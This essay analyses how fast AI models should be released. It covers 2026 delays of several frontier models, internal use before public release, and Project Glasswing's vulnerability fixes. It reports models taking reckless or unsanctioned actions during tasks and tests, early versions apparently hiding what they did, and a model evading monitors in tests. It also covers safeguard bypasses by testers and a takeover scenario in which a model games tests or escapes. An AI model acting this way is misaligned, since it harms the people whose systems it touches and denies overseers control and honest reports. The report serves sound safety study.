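Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up over time, as society becomes more confident. Irreversible damage is an important reason for starting slowly, because some sectors may be unable to return to the old technology when something goes wrong. The damage could then continue even after it was discovered. Schools, for example, might find it impossible to remove chatbots even after learning that they harmed pupils. Each sector that waits for more evidence avoids the risk of being stuck.

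The model also implies that faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because a disaster would do more harm. Unregulated companies adopt at the wrong pace if they don't bear all the damage they cause. In the working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), a rule that treats all sectors alike would help but would generally not fully correct this.

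The model concerns exposure rather than batch size, so it supports rolling out slowly after a large jump more clearly than avoiding the jump. But a large jump may also make earlier experience less useful than a small release would. A year without a disaster is good evidence about the safety of a slightly better AI system, but weaker evidence about one that can do tasks ten times as long.

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that the case for delay depends on how society learns. In the example with invented figures, evidence builds up over time, however few people use the technology. If people can learn about harms only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting, and Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, so that harms are discovered sooner.

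Whether wide use is a good way to learn about a model's harms depends on the harm. It is probably the only way to learn how chatbots affect homework, and a school can change its rules if the effect is bad. But it would be a dangerous way to learn whether a model helps people build biological weapons, because the first clear evidence could be an attack. For that kind of harm, developers have to rely on testing and on restricting who can use the model.

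### Keeping improvements from rivals

Frequent releases also show competitors what is possible, and competitors can train their own models on the released models' answers, as Anthropic accused Alibaba of doing. If this speeds up rivals, small releases could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and cancel some of the extra time they give society to adapt. A secret lead could also bring those capabilities sooner if rivals suspected it and worked faster to catch up.

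A company therefore has a commercial motive to keep improvements in reserve, both to protect what it has learned and to have a stronger model ready when a competitor launches. There is little public evidence of how often companies do this. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This shows that the company keeps research findings secret for competitive reasons, but not that it does the same with finished models.

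A company has less reason to hold back a model it could sell, because an unreleased model quickly loses its value as rivals catch up. If the closest rival is three months behind, a company that holds its best model back for three months loses its market lead and three months of sales. Holding back makes more commercial sense when a model is worth more to the company as a tool for its own research than as a product.

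## Models used inside the company before the public gets them

An AI company's staff and automated research systems often start using a new model well before the public can, and the model's faults can do damage from then on. Ordinary software that is finished but unreleased mostly sits unused, so a fault in it can't hurt anyone yet.

If the developer with six monthly improvements ships them all on 30 June, its staff can still use each one as soon as it is ready. Suppose January's improvement also makes the model more willing to delete files it should leave alone. Batching protects the public from this fault for five months, but the company's own files are at risk during that time. By June, staff are using a model five improvements ahead of the public one. This difference between a company's best internal model and its best public model is called the internal-public gap.

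### What can go wrong before release

A company has far fewer employees than customers, so a fault in an internal model reaches fewer people. But staff may give the model access to the company's code and computers, and to the training of the next model, so each failure can do more harm.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour alignment review that the company carried out before letting staff use the model widely. Anthropic had never held such a review before, but the model looked so capable during training that the company wanted to be sure it would not damage Anthropic's systems. Mythos Preview passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

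This was the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained by nearly every measure it had, and staff came to give it more freedom and less supervision than earlier models. But on rare occasions it took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and a few times early versions seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic also found some problems in its safety processes only after it had started using the model. A one-day review, like a short canary release, is unlikely to catch rare behaviour. When a model seems reliable, people watch it less closely, so its rare failures can do more damage.

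Testing can also cause harm. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model and happened during internal testing (MacRumors, 2026). Smaller public releases would therefore not have prevented it by themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

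OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not been monitoring every training run and test in which its models could use tools. Its new system checks a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

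Monitoring of this kind may become less effective as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra revealed less incriminating information in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In OpenAI's other tests, however, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions.

Internal use also has a safety benefit, because employees can find faults before customers encounter them. Anthropic planned to use what it learned from Mythos Preview to design safeguards for later public models. Whether internal use is worth the risk depends on how much harm the model could do with the access staff give it.

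### Four delays in 2026

In 2026, companies or the US government held back or withdrew four leading models. The main concern each time was that the model could help people attack computer systems.

| Model | Period without general access | Who could use it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February to 9 June (105 days), when Anthropic released a successor | Anthropic's staff and, from 7 April, selected partners |
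| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July (19 days), after three days of public use | No customers |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July (13 days) | OpenAI and about 20 approved companies, with more added before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September (27 days) | OpenAI, under stricter controls |

The periods for the two OpenAI models start when the company announced the restriction, so they leave out any earlier internal use.

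Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks without offering it to customers. On 7 April it gave access only to Project Glasswing's partners, for cybersecurity work, because the model's skill at exploiting software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks did not require this restriction. On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

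On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards, and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. It shut off both three days later because of a US government order. Before the launch, the government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

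The order recalled models already in use rather than delaying a launch. It followed Amazon's discovery of a way to make Fable search for software flaws despite those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

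Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary process for testing powerful models up to 30 days before wider release, but they were still designing it, according to Fortune (2026). The government reportedly approved the 9 July launch after more tests, though US authorities had not publicly confirmed the approval, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*.

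OpenAI slowed both the development and the release of Astra after warning on 7 August about the model's cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing work on its own model over such concerns. OpenAI moved work on Astra to more isolated systems, and much of that work stayed paused until the move was complete. OpenAI later reported that it had also delayed its largest planned round of reinforcement learning until 28 August.

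The version of Astra for most customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. Safety was one reason for the staged rollout in September. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also needed time to add computing capacity for such a large model.

### What the delays show about large jumps

Most of these delays were too short for much unreleased progress to build up. If the length of task that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, as METR recently estimated, a 13-day delay adds about 9% to that length and a 27-day delay about 19%. Astra's delay probably added less, because OpenAI slowed development at the same time. A 105-day delay would add 94% at the same rate, but Anthropic released the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 during that time, so the public did not get the whole increase at once.

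Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger advance than most of its earlier releases, and held it back from the public for that reason. The advance existed before staff began using the model, so the delay did not cause it. If large jumps and long delays tend to occur together, the jumps may be causing the delays.

Safeguards can fall behind when capability jumps sharply. Anthropic first used Mythos Preview in February, and in late May it still considered its safeguards too weak for a public release. OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and Astra's delay lasted less than a month. Smaller steps may have helped OpenAI's safeguards keep up, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic faced the problem first and OpenAI could learn from its experience.

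The four cases cannot show whether releasing these models immediately would have caused serious harm. If no major attack follows a delayed release, the delay or the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have been less dangerous than people feared. Fable's bypass shows that thousands of hours of testing can miss something that turns up within days of a launch, which is a reason to expect surprises from any large release. But if Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the recall was the worse mistake.

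### The argument against delaying only the public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues that a company should not delay a public release unless it also slows development and internal use. The author is mainly concerned that an AI could take control, either for its own purposes or on behalf of a few people.

The argument starts with a cycle in which a company uses a model internally to help build a better one, releases the better one, and then uses that to build the next. A model capable of taking over might not do so until the public can use it, but by then the models that built it have already shaped its goals. A company that checks for safety only before public release would therefore be checking too late. The argument's example is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which one AI system automates research and builds a misaligned successor,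 and company and government leaders are deferring to the successor within months.

Delaying the public release also has drawbacks in this account. Outsiders see less of what the newest models can do, so they are slower to understand the danger and respond. The company and a few officials have powerful tools that nobody else has. Independent researchers can't study the best models or use them for safety work. The author doubts that giving access to selected partners solves these problems, because most of the benefits come from wide use. The same concern applies to legal duties that a company must meet before public release but not before internal use.

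The risk from a gap between internal and public models depends on how much the internal model speeds up research. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, it concluded that AI had not caused the model's unusually large gains, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Internal models may have been speeding up research only slightly at that time. By October, METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the risk from such a gap is probably rising.

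The author concedes several points to the other side, starting with misuse. Delaying a model that could help people build biological weapons or mount severe cyberattacks probably makes the world safer in the short term. The author even thinks the best protection might be to keep public models well behind internal ones, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. But this would be expensive and take discipline, and if the public models later caught up in one jump, society could be less prepared than if progress had been steady. The author finds the balance unclear over one to five years, and thinks delay probably makes misuse worse over longer periods.

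The author thinks the largest downside of releasing a model publicly is plausibly that rivals can speed up their own research by using it or learning from its answers. A company could block requests that would help with advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

Waiting can also allow better checks, since staff who use a model for months may learn more about its alignment than they would from a short test. The author accepts this but would prefer companies to try a new model first on work with lower stakes than AI research. For a model that can nearly or fully automate that research, the post recommends releasing it to the public before using it internally. This reverses the usual order and would expose the public to faults that staff might otherwise have found.

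The author also doesn't think a company could simply keep a dangerous model private until it was safe. The model might appear safe in tests, influence the decision to release it, or escape. Someone could steal it, and competition would pressure the company to release it anyway.

In brief replies, one reader concluded that companies should delay development and internal use, and another guessed that internal models pose a much greater risk of takeover than public ones. If the second reader is right, the case for controlling internal use is stronger and doesn't depend on what happens at public release. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR had made the related criticism that existing safety policies focus too narrowly on tests before release and neglect the risks of internal use.

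Slowing development has a drawback that the post says little about. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable to control. In its revised policy, quoted by Axios, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe". OpenAI's slowdown was closest to what the post recommends, since it restricted internal work as well as the launch, but it lasted only a few weeks.

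The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic was worried about a less extreme outcome, in which almost anyone could cheaply break into flawed software. People who accept both assessments could still disagree about the delay if they give different weight to damage short of a catastrophe.

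### Whether defenders used the time

The best argument for Anthropic's delay is that it let defenders fix software before attackers had a similar tool. The only substantial measurements of this come from Project Glasswing.

By 22 May, partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were serious.

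Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance gives Anthropic's totals for May, and Anthropic published newer totals in November. The totals include flaws of every severity, some of them found by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
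| Flaws without a known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws repaired doubled, but the number still without a known repair tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers repaired about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to repair the flaws already reported. The actual time is probably shorter, because Anthropic misses some repairs and maintainers had received many of the reports only recently. Still, a delay of 105 days was clearly too short for open-source maintainers to repair everything the model could find.

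People also have to check each finding before they report it. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity counted 26,153 possible flaws, of which only 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers had fixed 18 of the disclosed flaws before Anthropic told them. Since other people can find the same flaws independently, attackers may too while a report waits for review.

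Garrity also questions how serious the flaws are. Where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Some of Anthropic's totals were also inconsistent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but these comparisons use Anthropic's published data. If many of the flaws are minor, a public release would have been less dangerous, so the delay would have prevented less harm.

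Public models also helped defenders. In three weeks, companies used Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, over three times the number of known open-source repairs by November. Anthropic says the companies were faster mainly because they could fix their own code directly, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Those volunteers would probably benefit more from money and staff to check reports and write repairs than from a longer delay.

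How much time a delay gains also depends on competitors. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview in February, and by late June the US government thought OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities. If OpenAI had released that model without strong safeguards, attackers would have had a comparable tool even if Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview.

### Releasing a restricted version

A company can narrow the gap between its internal and public models without giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and OpenAI did with Astra. Outsiders could then see and use most of the advance while the partners continued their repairs.

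This works only as well as the safeguards that separate the two versions. A member of the UK's AI Security Institute said its team got around some of Fable's safeguards within a few hours of getting access (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a method that defeated them broadly.

Stronger safeguards also make the public version less useful. Anthropic set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work, and might stop long-running agents even on tasks unrelated to security. Defenders outside the vetted programmes may therefore get less help than the model could give them.
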